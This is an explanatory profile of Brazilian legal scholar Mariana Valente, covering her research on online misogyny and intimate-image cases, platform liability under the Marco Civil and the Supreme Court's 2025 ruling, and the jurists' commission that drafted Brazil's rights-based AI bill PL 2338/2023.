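# Mariana Valente on AI regulation and platform governance in Brazil

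## Who Mariana Valente is, and her research on gender and the internet

Mariana Valente is a Brazilian legal scholar who studies how law responds to digital technology. She is an assistant professor at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland and associate director of InternetLab, a São Paulo research centre that she helped to found. In 2022 she sat on the commission of jurists that the Senate's president created to draft an AI statute. The draft became PL 2338/2023, Brazil's main AI bill (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill). By then she had studied gender violence on the internet for eight years, and had seen that even a good statute can do little when lawyers don't use it.

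### Career

Valente trained as a data-processing technician before studying law at the University of São Paulo, where she earned a bachelor's degree in 2009, a master's in 2013 and a doctorate in 2018. ILE-HSG, the St. Gallen institute where she is vice president, gives these dates in its profile *Mariana Valente*. She was legal coordinator of São Paulo's Museum of Modern Art from 2009 to 2012, and from 2019 to 2021 she coordinated the Brazilian branch of Creative Commons, which writes free licences for sharing creative work. This experience in culture and copyright is relevant to the AI bill's copyright rules. She sat on TikTok's safety council in Brazil in 2021 and 2022, so she has advised one of the companies whose duties she writes about.

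Her profiles differ on her current posts. University of St.Gallen's *Assistent Professor Valente*, her faculty page, still lists her as a member of the Senate commission, which ended in 2022. St. Gallen Symposium's *Prof. Mariana Valente*, a more recent biography, describes that role in the past tense and also lists a government working group on deepfakes. She chairs the Law and Policy Strategy Group of the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body, according to IPIE's *Mariana Valente*.

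### InternetLab and its funders

Valente has helped run InternetLab since its founding in 2014. The centre uses its research on human rights and technology to try to influence public policy, so its reports usually end with recommendations to Congress, the courts and the platforms.

Foundations and a public funder paid for InternetLab's gender research. The Ford Foundation funded the study of court rulings that Valente, Neris and colleagues (2016) published as *O Corpo é o Código* ("The Body Is the Code"). The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body, has supported Valente's 2023 book and all three editions of MonitorA, InternetLab's project on abuse of election candidates. InternetLab's *MonitorA* page also lists Luminate and Reset as funding partners for the 2022 elections. No technology company appears in these credits, but they cover only individual projects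 and don't show whether such companies fund the centre's other work.

### How Brazil makes law

A bill in Brazil has to pass both chambers of Congress, the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies. The chamber where it starts votes first, and the other reviews the bill. The bill fails if the reviewing chamber rejects it. If that chamber amends it, the first chamber decides whether to keep the changes. The president then signs the bill or vetoes all or part of it, and Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority in each chamber. PL 2338/2023 started in the Senate, so the Chamber of Deputies reviews it.

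The Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), Brazil's Supreme Court, makes the final rulings on the Constitution. It can strike down all or part of a statute, and it sometimes fills a gap that Congress has left. Gomes, Libório and colleagues (2021) note in *Monitora* that Brazil's racism law covers race, ethnicity, religion and national origin, and that the STF held that it also covers hostility towards LGBT people. Campaigners on online abuse have therefore been able to press their case in both Congress and the STF, and Valente's research follows both.

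### Ninety rulings on intimate images

Valente works in the sociology of law, which uses social science methods to study legal institutions. Like conventional legal scholars, researchers in this field ask whether a statute covers an act, but they also investigate who invokes the statute, what judges do with it, and which victims never reach a court.

*O Corpo é o Código* is the clearest example of the method. In 2013 two teenage girls killed themselves after former boyfriends circulated intimate videos of them, and many people in the public debate came to believe that Brazil lacked laws for "revenge porn". Valente and her three co-authors spent a year, from 2015 to 2016, checking whether that was true. They did one case study, searched the appeal rulings of the São Paulo state court, the largest in the country, and interviewed fifteen people, including lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders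 and activists.

A search for "revenge porn" found nothing, because the judges didn't use the term. The team tried 49 combinations of other keywords and at first kept only the 36 rulings in which the two people had been a couple. Appeal rulings often describe the facts too briefly to show what relationship the people had, so the researchers dropped that requirement and ended with 90 rulings, 36 criminal and 54 civil.

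The supposed legal vacuum mostly did not exist. Of the 18 criminal cases with adult victims, 15 ended in conviction. But only two of the 18 concerned the actual spread of images. In the rest, men had typically used the images as leverage for threats, extortion or rape, often without posting anything. Valente and colleagues had expected the law on children and adolescents to protect victims better, but found the reverse, with only 9 of 17 rulings going against the defendant. Some judges doubted that the defendant knew the girl's age. The statute's definition of pornography also required explicit sexual activity or a display of genitals, which excluded some nude pictures.

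Of the 54 civil cases, 38 were against internet companies, which suggests that victims cared most about getting the images taken down. Awards against individuals could be inconsistent. One woman, a bank employee in a small town, sued everyone on a list of 48 email addresses that had received photographs of a couple having sex, with her name attached. An appeal judge calculated that she would collect more than R$200,000 if she won every case, thought that too much, and cut one defendant's payment from R$8,000 to R$2,000. In a parallel appeal over the same email, another panel upheld an award of R$6,000.

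The most far-reaching finding was that, in cases involving intimate images, lawyers mostly didn't cite the Maria da Penha Law, the 2006 statute on domestic violence. The law lets a judge order an abuser to stay away, and it takes a case out of the courts for petty offences. The researchers had assumed lawyers would cite it because it already covered psychological violence by a partner or former partner. Judges hadn't applied it because nobody had asked them to. The researchers had thought it unnecessary to amend the statute to mention intimate images, but this finding changed their minds. Congress made such an amendment in 2018 with the Rose Leonel Law, which lists violation of a woman's intimacy as a form of psychological violence.

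All of this evidence comes from appeals in one state. Minor offences such as defamation usually stay in the petty courts, whose appeals are heard elsewhere, and a victim of defamation had to hire her own lawyer within six months of learning who had defamed her. So the high conviction rate covers only the cases that reached these appeals, and we can't infer from it how the ordinary victim fared.

The case study, a partial check on this, covered the "Top 10", lists on which teenagers in poor districts of São Paulo ranked girls by their supposed sexual behaviour. The lists spread by phone and then onto walls near schools, and reports of two suicide attempts followed. Many of the lists involved no nudity, so rules on intimate images didn't fit them. Activists who worked with the girls, most of whom were Black, distrusted the police and the courts and wanted education instead of prosecution. This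 finding rests on very few interviews, but it goes against the assumption that victims want a new criminal offence, and Valente has been wary of criminal law ever since.

### Counting abuse of women candidates

MonitorA, which InternetLab runs with the feminist magazine AzMina, shifted the research focus from courtrooms to elections. Valente co-wrote the first report, on the 2020 municipal elections. The later editions list her as a collaborator, so their conclusions are better attributed to InternetLab and its partners than to her.

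In 2020 the team followed 175 candidates, 147 women and 28 men, chosen to vary in party, region, race, age and sexuality. It collected 1.6 million tweets, along with comments from Instagram and YouTube, filtered them with a list of offensive terms, and had people read what was left. Gomes and colleagues counted 1,261 offensive tweets aimed at the women in the first month, about 40 a day. Moral slurs made up 42 per cent of them and mockery of the women's weight 27 per cent. Joice Hasselmann, a right-wing candidate for mayor of São Paulo, was called "Peppa", after the cartoon pig, a nickname that a son of President Jair Bolsonaro had used against her.

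Only one tweet in that count was a threat. I think that is as significant as the daily average, because it means criminal law would apply to very little of this material.

According to the report, users attacked men mainly as bad managers or for their ideology, and women for their bodies, minds and morals. This comparison is weaker than the count because the first-round sample included only four men. The second round, with 35 women and 23 men, is a fairer basis for it.

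By 2022 the team no longer felt it had to prove that the problem existed, and turned to the harder question of which hostile comments platforms should remove. In *MonitorA 2022*, Araújo, Libório and colleagues (2023) separate insults from attacks. Insults are rude, but users direct them at men and women alike, and in principle they should stay up. An attack is meant to mark the candidate as inferior, often with words that have a history of use against women, Black people or other marginalised groups, and it should come down. They concede that the line blurs in practice, because a flood of insults can do more to drive a woman out of politics than a single attack.

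A search reported in the same edition found twelve court cases under a 2021 law against political violence towards women. Four concerned irregularities by parties, and of the eight about harassment or threats, only one had clearly happened on a digital platform. Federal prosecutors separately reported 62 cases, but gave too little detail to analyse them. As with the Maria da Penha Law, institutions had barely implemented what Congress had passed.

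Because platforms had restricted researchers' access to data, the project relied on YouTube in 2024, mainly on broadcasts of election debates. For *MonitorA 2024*, Araújo, Branco and colleagues (2025) collected some 1.39 million comments from 108 channels. Roughly one in ten (136,342) contained at least one potentially offensive term, though such comments are not necessarily offensive. InternetLab also reports that women were 15 per cent of second-round candidates and drew 68.2 per cent of the offensive comments during debates.

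Counts like these can't show that abuse changes what women do. In an independent study, Luise Koch and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tracked candidates over eleven months around Brazil's 2022 elections and found that the women tweeted less after weeks of heavier misogynistic abuse. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed, but the order of events is the one Valente's account predicts. ALIGN's *Technology-facilitated gender-based violence against women in politics in Brazil* (2025) adds evidence that Black women in politics face abuse that mixes misogyny with racism.

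### The book on online misogyny

Valente brought this work together in a book for general readers, published in Portuguese in 2023. That edition was a finalist for the Jabuti Academic Award, a leading Brazilian book prize. Springer published an updated, open-access English edition, *Online Misogyny in Brazil*, in 2026.

*Misoginia na internet* (Valente, 2023) covers the decade from 2012 to 2022 and is organised around the laws of those years. Valente argues that online abuse of women went from something the public hardly recognised to something named in law, and that feminist movements did much to bring about this change. Statutes both reflect the change and advance it, because a new legal category gives later victims a claim they can make.

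The 2018 law is named after Rose Leonel, a television journalist. In 2005 her former boyfriend began emailing intimate pictures of her, some of them faked, to her friends, family and colleagues, along with her phone numbers. Within two months she had lost her job. She brought four lawsuits, and in 2010 a court sentenced him to almost two years in prison. At the time, the law treated such acts against adults mainly as crimes against honour, as if the harm were to the woman's reputation. Several later bills in Congress proposed moving the offence to the chapter on sexual freedom, which protects the woman's integrity instead.

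The choice of the word "violence" matters. Valente recalls that in 2015, student film-makers interviewing her and a colleague were surprised to hear them use it for things that happened online; none of the students' other interviewees had done so. That same year, opponents of a feminist campaign at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Brazil flooded the campaign with images of beaten and raped women. One of their videos accused the organisers of wanting to end free speech online to protect feminists, and objected to their saying "violence" instead of "abuse".

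In answer to the objection to the word, Valente grants that violence has no fixed definition and that societies keep renegotiating what it covers. But a 1994 inter-American convention, which Brazil has ratified, already defines violence against women to include gender-based conduct that causes psychological suffering, and it does not exempt digital conduct. A threat by text message should count in law like a threat in the street. This argument works well for threats and intimate images but less well for harsh political speech, which can also cause suffering. MonitorA ran into this difficulty with insults and attacks.

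Valente takes the concept of "misogyny" in her title from the philosopher Kate Manne, who defines it as a system that polices women's subordination and punishes those who step out of line, whatever any individual man may feel. Under this definition, nobody has to prove that a harasser hates women. It also helps Valente address some awkward survey data. In a 2021 American survey by Pew Research that she cites, more men than women reported online harassment, 43 per cent against 38, but 47 per cent of the women thought it had happened because of their gender, against 18 per cent of the men. Her case therefore rests far more on why women are targeted and what it does to them than on how often it happens.

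She writes as a participant in these disputes, which the book says she followed throughout as a researcher and feminist activist. In an interview for the University of St.Gallen's *Online misogyny* (2026), she counted eight laws that Congress had passed in response to this kind of abuse. She criticised the latest, a 2025 law on deepfakes, for again using criminal law to send a message while giving too little attention to enforcement, support for victims and the responsibility of platforms. She would also require AI developers to prevent malicious use. She said the aim is to stop misogyny from working as "censorship that prices women out of participation", and she doesn't think that ridding the internet of all hostile speech is possible or desirable.

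## What platforms should owe for what users post

If a man posts a death threat against a woman on a social network, she can sue him and a prosecutor can charge him. Intermediary liability rules determine whether the network is also responsible, which depends mostly on when that responsibility begins. It could begin as soon as the threat appears, once the woman reports it, or only after the company ignores a judge's order to remove it. The earlier it begins, the more reason the company has to delete anything that might cause trouble. In 2014 Brazil chose to require a court order, with an exception for intimate images. In 2025 the STF ruled that this no longer protected people well enough.

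### Articles 19 and 21 of the Marco Civil

The 2014 rule is in the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's framework law on internet use. The law grew out of opposition to a cybercrime bill that activists nicknamed "digital AI-5", after the military dictatorship's most repressive decree. The activists wanted a civil law on users' rights instead, and in 2009 the Ministry of Justice opened an online public consultation on such a law.

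Under Article 19, a platform owes damages for a user's post only if it has disobeyed a specific court order to take the post down. It may still delete posts under its own rules. Valente says supporters wanted judges, not companies, to decide what was unlawful. They also expected that companies would delete lawful posts to be safe if they could be held liable for any post. And they thought Brazil's legal culture was lenient towards censorship, especially by the powerful. This last reason is hard to reconcile with the first, because the judges who were supposed to protect speech belong to the same legal culture.

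Article 21 covers nudity and private sexual acts published without the consent of the people shown. The platform becomes liable if it fails to act diligently after a notice from the victim or her legal representative, even without a court order. Congress was close to finishing the Marco Civil when the two suicides of 2013 made national news, and the bill's rapporteur, Alessandro Molon, attributed the new article to the public reaction. His first draft didn't say who had to send the notice. Digital rights activists feared that people would use the article to clear all nudity off the internet, so Molon required the notice to come from the person in the image.

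Valente thinks the exception makes sense even on Article 19's own reasoning, because publishing such an image isn't an exercise of free expression. It is also usually clear what the image is, so platforms are unlikely to delete lawful posts by mistake. Lawyers and prosecutors interviewed for her 2016 study said that platforms had begun responding faster. In 2012 Google told the actress Carolina Dieckmann's lawyer that it had technical reasons for not changing its search results. In 2015 it created a form for victims to request the removal of links. But Google attributed the change to disturbing stories of revenge porn, so Article 21 may be only part of the reason.

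### Valente's case for regulating moderation

Valente makes her fullest argument about platforms in her 2023 book. She starts from a worry that they remove too much, and she doesn't treat every deletion as a gain for women. In 2023 Instagram deleted several collages by Elisa Riemer, a lesbian feminist artist who works with old pictures of nude women and of sculptures, although its rules allowed nudity in paintings and sculptures. It also told her that only 10 per cent of her followers would see her posts for the next two months. An appeal can fix such a mistake, but few people will care about an activist's post that comes back after the political dispute is over.

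Slow removal also does harm, and her evidence for this is stronger. A platform can act on a victim's notice much faster than a court can, and an intimate picture can spread widely while the victim waits for a ruling. Platforms also don't always enforce their own rules. When gangs in the state of Ceará used social networks to announce which girls they would kill, Facebook removed the posts and accounts only after journalists contacted it. Many platforms also leave up more abuse of public figures, on the theory that they can tolerate it. Valente objects that this ignores how misogyny drives women journalists and politicians offline.

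Some of the worst abuse contains no unlawful posts. Valente describes hundreds of people telling a Black woman candidate to give up because she doesn't deserve to be there. Each comment is legal and probably within the platform's rules, but together they can wear her down, and she has to spend hours reading, reporting and blocking. No rule about individual posts can deal with this, whether it requires a notice or a court order.

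She therefore looks at how platforms work as systems. Twitter pushed posts towards strangers, while people on Instagram mostly talked to accounts they had chosen to follow. In 2020, Twitter users attacked Erika Hilton, a trans woman then running for São Paulo's city council, more than any other candidate in InternetLab's sample, and 8.5 per cent of the comments aimed at her contained insults. On Instagram in 2022, the most common words in comments to her were supportive. Valente takes this as evidence that design matters. That is plausible, but the elections differed as well as the platforms, and by 2022 Hilton was a much better-known politician with more admirers.

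Platforms already decide every day what people may say, under rules they write and enforce themselves, and the Marco Civil left this unregulated. Valente wants public rules to limit this power. She faults the companies for publishing no satisfactory figures on misogyny and racism or on their own response to them, for spending too little on moderators who understand the local context, and for giving users almost no say in the rules. She also wants researchers to have access to data, and regulation to cover business models that profit from whatever holds people's attention.

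The argument supports duties of transparency and care better than it supports any particular liability rule. Valente writes that the Marco Civil model "shows its limitations", but also that many who want to change it underestimate the danger of censorship. Beyond intimate images, she doesn't say which kinds of post should be exempt from the court-order requirement, a question the STF later had to answer.

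### What InternetLab told the court

Five years before the book, InternetLab had defended Article 19 in the STF with an amicus brief, a submission from an outside party that wants to inform the judges. InternetLab (2018) argued that Congress had already weighed free expression against honour, image and privacy, after a consultation that drew more than 2,000 contributions. It warned that if a notice alone could make a platform liable, nobody independent would check whether a complaint was justified, and people could use abusive notices to intimidate and censor.

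The brief's other main argument was that liability on notice is typical of authoritarian states such as China, Venezuela, Iran, Russia and Rwanda. In Russia, for example, the banned "extremist" material included a caricature of President Putin wearing make-up. But the comparison is only partly convincing. According to WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford's database of liability laws, most safe-harbour rules rely on notices, and Brazil's demand for a court order was unusual. The Russian system is repressive because government bodies can order removals on vague grounds without a judge. The brief's argument about abusive notices is better, because it applies in a democracy too.

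The brief gives InternetLab's position, and Valente, though a director, may not share every view in it. The centre's position did change, and by late 2025 two of its staff were writing that Article 19 had become insufficient and that Brazil needed broader regulation. Valente had already leaned this way in her 2023 book, but no earlier statement of hers on the general rule has turned up, so it's unclear whether she changed her mind.

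### The "Fake News bill"

Congress had its own chance to set duties for platforms with PL 2630/2020. The version the Senate passed in June 2020, weeks after the bill was introduced, dealt mainly with disinformation. It restricted fake accounts and undisclosed bots, made platforms label advertising and publish transparency reports, and required messaging services to keep records of messages forwarded on a large scale. Digital rights groups saw this record-keeping as mass surveillance.

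In the Chamber, the bill became a proposal for a general law on platforms. The 2023 text required large companies to assess and reduce the risks their services created, explain removals and hear appeals. It also made them liable for illegal content they were paid to promote, and added special duties during crises. Opponents called it a censorship bill, and Google linked to a post against it from its Brazilian home page. The Chamber was due to vote on 2 May 2023, but the rapporteur, Orlando Silva, asked for a delay and the speaker withdrew the bill from the agenda. It never came back to a vote. Massaro and Reis (2025), in *From Shield to Scrutiny*, say it was shelved in 2024.

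Valente was writing while the bill was still pending. Its duties on moderation and transparency fit her argument well, but she attacked a clause that extended parliamentary immunity to what members of Congress posted online. The clause's supporters feared that platforms would ban politicians, as they had banned Donald Trump. Valente answered that Brazilian politicians' words had done much to encourage violence against women. She also complained that gender had quickly dropped out of the main proposals. She preferred the approach of a separate bill by the deputy Guilherme Boulos, which set duties for platforms on misogyny without creating a crime. Massaro and Reis both work at InternetLab, but their article doesn't assess the successive versions of PL 2630, so it can't be taken as the institution's position on the bill's clauses.

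On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a digital markets bill, PL 4675/2025, which now goes to the Senate, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The bill regulates competition, not content, and would let the antitrust authority, Cade, impose special obligations on certain large digital companies.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

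With PL 2630 gone, the STF acted first. It had two appeals before it. In one, a woman had reported a fake Facebook profile that impersonated her and insulted her friends, and Facebook left it up. In the other, a teacher asked Orkut, Google's old social network, to delete a community that she said damaged her honour and image. Orkut refused because it found no breach of the law or its rules. Both women had to go to court to get the material removed.

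On 26 June 2025 the justices declared Article 19 partly unconstitutional, by the 8 to 3 majority recorded in STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*. The Court heard appeals for clarification and issued its final text on 17 June 2026. Until Congress writes a new law, the liability rules are these, as WILMap and Massaro and Reis set them out:

- For crimes and other unlawful acts in general, a platform is liable if it fails to remove a post after a notice. The same goes for accounts that someone reports as fake.
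- For attacks on a person's honour, such as defamation, Article 19 still applies and the platform can wait for a court order. But once a court has found a post unlawful, the platform has to remove identical copies on notice. Email, closed video meetings and private messages also stay under the old rule.
- For unlawful content in paid advertisements, boosted posts or networks of bots, the Court presumes that the platform is at fault, even without a notice. The platform can escape liability by proving that it acted diligently and in good time.
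- For a closed list of serious content, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and violence against women, a platform is liable if its systems fail and the material circulates on a large scale. A single post isn't enough.

The Court added duties that resemble parts of the shelved bill. Platforms must run a system for notices, give users due process, publish yearly transparency reports and keep a complaint channel open to people without an account. They must also have a legal representative in Brazil.

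An important safeguard for speech in the 2026 text lets a platform keep a reported post up if it shows "a reasonable doubt as to its unlawfulness" (Agência Brasil's *Brazil*, 2026). The Court also said it wasn't creating strict liability, which would make platforms pay even when they had done nothing wrong. It gave companies 60 days to put the measures against serious content in place. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's note *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers*, the justices left out some criteria they had discussed, so several questions about how the system will work remain open.

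### One candidate under the old and new rules

Suppose a woman is running for city council and her former partner posts an intimate picture of her on a social network. Before the ruling, she could send the company a notice under Article 21, and it had to act or face liability. She can still do this, since the Court used Article 21 as the model for its new general rule.

Next, a rival's supporter posts a false story that she stole from a charity. Under the old law the platform could leave the post up until a judge ordered its removal, and it still can. But once she has won in court, she can now have identical posts taken down by sending a notice, without going back to the judge. If the supporter pays the platform to promote the story, she could try to rely on the presumption of fault, though the platform would no doubt reply that a claim about honour needs a court order.

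Then thousands of misogynist comments reach the candidate over a weekend. Before the ruling, she needed a court order identifying each comment, so the platform's liability was almost theoretical. Now she can report threats directly to the platform, and if bots are posting the abuse, the platform may be liable even without notice. But most of the abuse in InternetLab's 2020 count consisted of insults, not threats. A platform could call each insult an attack on honour and wait for a court order. The candidate could answer that the insults together amount to large-scale violence against women, and that the platform's systems failed. Both readings have some support in the ruling, which doesn't define how much abuse counts as large-scale.

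If the comments only tell her to give up, she probably gets nothing, because they aren't unlawful. So the ruling helps least against the kind of pile-on that is Valente's main concern. Still, the duty it places on platforms to maintain adequate systems is closer to what Valente asked for than a notice or a court order.

### Objections from both sides

Several defenders of Article 19 objected to treating the whole internet as if it were social media. NIC.br, which runs Brazil's domain registry, told the Court that nobody holds the makers of pens and paper responsible for what people write with them. The analogy works for a simple hosting service but is weak for a company that ranks and recommends posts. NIC.br accepted different liability rules for different providers, as long as the criteria were clear. Massaro and Reis point out that the new rules cover blogs, forums and volunteer-run encyclopaedias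 as well as the largest platforms, and that small projects can't absorb the same legal costs.

At the Court's 2023 hearing, lawyers for Google and Meta opposed a change, saying that it wouldn't make the internet safer and that better self-regulation would (Pontes, 2023). The Facebook case is a fair counterargument, since the company's reporting system had failed the woman who used it.

The most serious objection is that platforms will delete too much. Massaro and Reis argue that "unlawful acts" is such a broad category that companies may remove legitimate posts about drug policy or reproductive rights. Brazil also has thousands of judges, and one might find a systemic failure in ten posts where another would require hundreds. Artigo 19 (2025), the Brazilian branch of a free-expression group, likewise criticises the uncertainty of the duty of care and the presumption of liability. The later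 "reasonable doubt" defence partly addresses this concern, but a platform has to prove the doubt, and deleting the post will often be cheaper.

Those who wanted wider liability argued first that Article 19 put the burden of delay on victims, who had to find a lawyer and win a court order while the platform lost nothing by waiting. Almeida (2025), in *Big Tech, the Supreme Court and Brazil's New Era of Civil Liability*, describes the result as near-total immunity. The law school FGV Direito Rio (2023) told the STF that the rule risked leaving platforms passive while others violated people's rights, but it asked the justices to reinterpret the article rather than abolish it. Justice Dias Toffoli, rapporteur in the Facebook case, went much further and proposed strict liability for a wide range of content.

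From this perspective, the exception for honour is the ruling's biggest gap. A woman in the teacher's position would still need a court order. Massaro and Reis count the exception as a major achievement, because most lawsuits meant to harass journalists in Brazil rely on claims about honour. Both points are right, but they conflict, because a rule that let a candidate remove insults quickly would also let a corrupt mayor remove a reporter's stories. Article 21 avoids this problem because it covers nude images, so a mayor can't use it against a news story.

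Before the hearing, Kira and Coutinho (2023) warned the Court in *O artigo 19 do MCI e a nova regulação das plataformas digitais* that regulating through fixed categories of content wouldn't be effective, but the ruling uses many such categories. Massaro and Reis also want the next law to move beyond liability for particular kinds of content and address platforms' design and moderation systems, taking their size into account. Valente argued for something close to this in 2023, but a limited search found no response from her to the ruling, so her colleagues' view of it shouldn't be taken as hers.

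## The commission of jurists and a rights-based AI law

In September 2021, the Chamber of Deputies passed PL 21/2020, a short AI bill consisting mostly of principles. The Senate's president then asked a commission of jurists, including Valente, to write a replacement. The commission's draft kept general principles but added rights for anyone affected by an AI system and duties that increase with the system's risk.

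### PL 21/2020

Under PL 21/2020, AI had to serve a beneficial purpose, respect people's rights, avoid discrimination, and be transparent and safe. But the wording was soft, and the non-discrimination principle, for example, only required mitigating the possibility that someone would use a system to discriminate. People had a right to know when they were communicating with an AI system. If the system posed a high risk to fundamental rights, they could also learn the general criteria it followed, unless that would reveal trade secrets.

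Under the bill, a person harmed by an AI system would normally have to prove that the developer or operator had acted carelessly in order to hold them liable. Consumers would not have to prove this, because the bill kept the strict liability in Brazil's Consumer Defence Code. Existing regulators would enforce the law, each in its own sector. The bill set no fines and put nobody in charge of coordinating the regulators.

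Its author, the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, defended this restraint at the commission's first meeting (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). He said that he and his colleagues had deliberately not tried to foresee everything AI might involve. They wanted Brazil to develop its own AI, with patents and university research that would make the country richer. At a later hearing, Samanta Oliveira, speaking for an association of online businesses, pointed out that sectors such as finance and health already had regulators and rules that applied to AI (Senado Federal, *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

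Critics said the bill gave people too few enforceable rights. Clara Iglesias Keller, a member of the commission, wanted it to spell out rights and procedures, including a way to contest the use of an AI system. She also objected to Article 3, which encouraged self-regulation, because specialists advise against that where fundamental rights are at stake.

Speakers at the hearings agreed with much of this. The rapporteur, Laura Schertel Mendes, reported firm criticism of fault-based liability when she summed up on 18 May, in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). One speaker had noted that none of the three AI bills before the commission contained a procedure for assessing risk. Mendes added that principles can guide judges well but don't always guide developers as well. This is the best argument against PL 21/2020, since a developer who knows only that a system must be fair still doesn't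 know which tests to run.

### How the commission worked

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the commission on 17 February 2022. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Mendes, a scholar of data protection law, was also a member. The other 16 members included many law professors and practising lawyers, as well as an official from the data protection authority and Senate staff.

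The commission had 120 days, later extended by another 120. It held twelve public panels over four days in April and May, with about 60 speakers, and a two-day international seminar in June. It also received 102 written submissions, according to Cueva's closing speech (Senado Federal, *Discurso Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). One of them, *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, by Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) for the research institute IRIS, covers principles, transparency and explanation.

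After the hearings, the members split into five subgroups to draft different chapters. The subgroups dealt with concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk categories and impact assessment, innovation, and supervision. Valente coordinated one of them, but it's unclear which, because the Senate's records list the coordinators separately from the subgroups.

The members approved the draft unanimously on 1 December, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). They delivered it to the Senate five days later with a report of more than 900 pages. Danilo Doneda, a pioneer of Brazilian data protection law who had coordinated another subgroup, died between the vote and the delivery.

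At the final meeting, Cueva said members had voiced their opinions intensely in internal meetings but very little in public ones (Senado Federal, *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Mendes had already called the report a collective work. The draft is therefore good evidence of what Valente was willing to support, but it can't show which parts she wrote or what she gave up to reach agreement.

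### What Valente said

At the first meeting, Valente spoke for herself and said she wanted a law that balanced encouragement for the technology with rights to privacy, non-discrimination and self-determination. She also thought the commission should recognise where the technology was still too immature, and leave room to intervene later. She listed three topics that she thought had received too little attention, but didn't criticise PL 21/2020 by name.

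Valente asked what special requirements should apply when public bodies use algorithms to make decisions about citizens, especially vulnerable ones. She also said that the risk of some uses might be so high compared with the possible benefit that the law should prohibit them, and gave facial recognition in policing as an example that several countries were debating. She also raised the issue of copyright in the databases that AI developers need.

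On 29 April, Valente and Victor Marcel Pinheiro moderated the panel on AI's economic and social benefits. Most of the speakers came from business. She asked them what a law could concretely do about biased judgments, discrimination, unrepresentative data and threats to safety. Rogéria Leoni Cruz, legal director of the Albert Einstein hospital in São Paulo, gave the most practical answer, suggesting that the law make it possible to find out which information had influenced a result and require monitoring for harmful effects and loss of accuracy over time. The draft's rules on explanation and monitoring later addressed similar issues.

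### The text of 2023

Pacheco introduced the draft in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023. Its principles did not differ sharply from those of the earlier bill. Palhares and Villela (2023), in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*, note that both drew on recommendations by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The main changes were in the chapters after the principles.

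Article 5 lists the rights of people affected by AI, and the next articles explain how to use them:

- **Information (Article 7).** People can find out beforehand that they will be dealing with an AI system.
- **Explanation (Article 8).** They can ask why a system reached a decision, recommendation or prediction about them. The answer has to be free and understandable, and it has to come within 15 days, which the company or public body can extend once.
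- **Challenge (Article 9).** They can contest a decision that has legal effects or significantly affects their interests, and correct the data behind it.
- **Human review (Article 10).** They can ask a person to step in or review such a decision. If that is demonstrably impossible, the operator has to offer an effective alternative.
- **Non-discrimination (Article 12).** The ban covers indirect discrimination too, where a seemingly neutral criterion puts a particular group at a disadvantage.

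Article 5 also includes rights to privacy and data protection. The rights in the article apply to systems at every level of risk, but the rights to challenge a decision and to have a human review it depend on how seriously the decision affects the person.

The risk-based part of the law regulates the companies and public bodies that supply or operate AI. Before putting a system on the market, the supplier has to check which risk class the system belongs to.

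| Class | Examples | Main duties | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk (Article 14) | Harmful subliminal manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable groups; general social scoring by the state | Prohibited | Strict |
| High risk (Article 17) | Credit scoring, access to essential services, hiring, education, medical diagnosis | Impact assessment, testing, record-keeping, measures against bias | Strict |
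| Other systems | Film recommendations | Transparency and basic governance | Presumed fault |

Under strict liability, each supplier or operator pays in proportion to its part in the harm. Under presumed fault, a supplier or operator can avoid paying by proving it wasn't to blame. Consumers keep the protection of the Consumer Defence Code in either case. These rules are in Articles 27 to 29.

An algorithmic impact assessment, under Articles 22 to 26, is a study of what a high-risk system could do to people's rights. The assessors need technical, scientific and legal knowledge, and enough independence to do the job. They identify the risks, set out measures to reduce them, monitor the results, and update the study while the system is in use. The main conclusions must be public, except for trade secrets. But experts have no agreed method for these assessments, so a company could meet the duty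 with a long document that changes little about the system.

Article 32 requires the federal government to choose a supervisory authority. The authority could suspend a system or impose a fine of up to R$50 million per violation, capped for companies at 2 per cent of their revenue in Brazil. It could also add to the lists of banned and high-risk uses.

### Why combine rights with risk

At the June seminar, Alessandro Mantelero of the Polytechnic University of Turin distinguished two ways to assess AI (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). One weighs risks against benefits and treats efficiency as equal to human rights, so better traffic management might justify some limits on free movement. The other puts rights first, and economic interests alone can't override them. The commission's draft follows the second approach. It gives people rights regardless of a system's risk class, which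 determines how much a company has to do in advance.

The risk classes and the individual rights make up for each other's weaknesses. Without individual rights, someone harmed by a system that lawmakers had left off the high-risk list would have little to rely on. But if the law had only those rights, nobody would have to look for problems until a victim complained. Many victims never find out that an algorithm was involved, so it is sensible to impose duties that apply before anyone complains. Valente and her colleagues had seen the same difficulty with the Maria da Penha Law, which did little for victims of intimate-image abuse when their lawyers didn't cite it.

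That connection comes from her research, not from her speeches to the commission. At the first meeting she asked for the protection of rights and for bans where the risk was too high, which is consistent with the draft, but she didn't explain how the two should fit together. Mendes gave the fuller public explanation, saying that Brazil was a very unequal society with structural racism and that reducing the risks of AI would also give companies more legal certainty.

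The Brazilian draft put individual rights, risk classes and civil liability into one statute, unlike the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when the commission was writing. The EU law, adopted in 2024, works largely like product safety law, and most of its duties fall on the companies that make or use high-risk systems. It gives individuals a right to an explanation only for certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and it leaves compensation to other laws.

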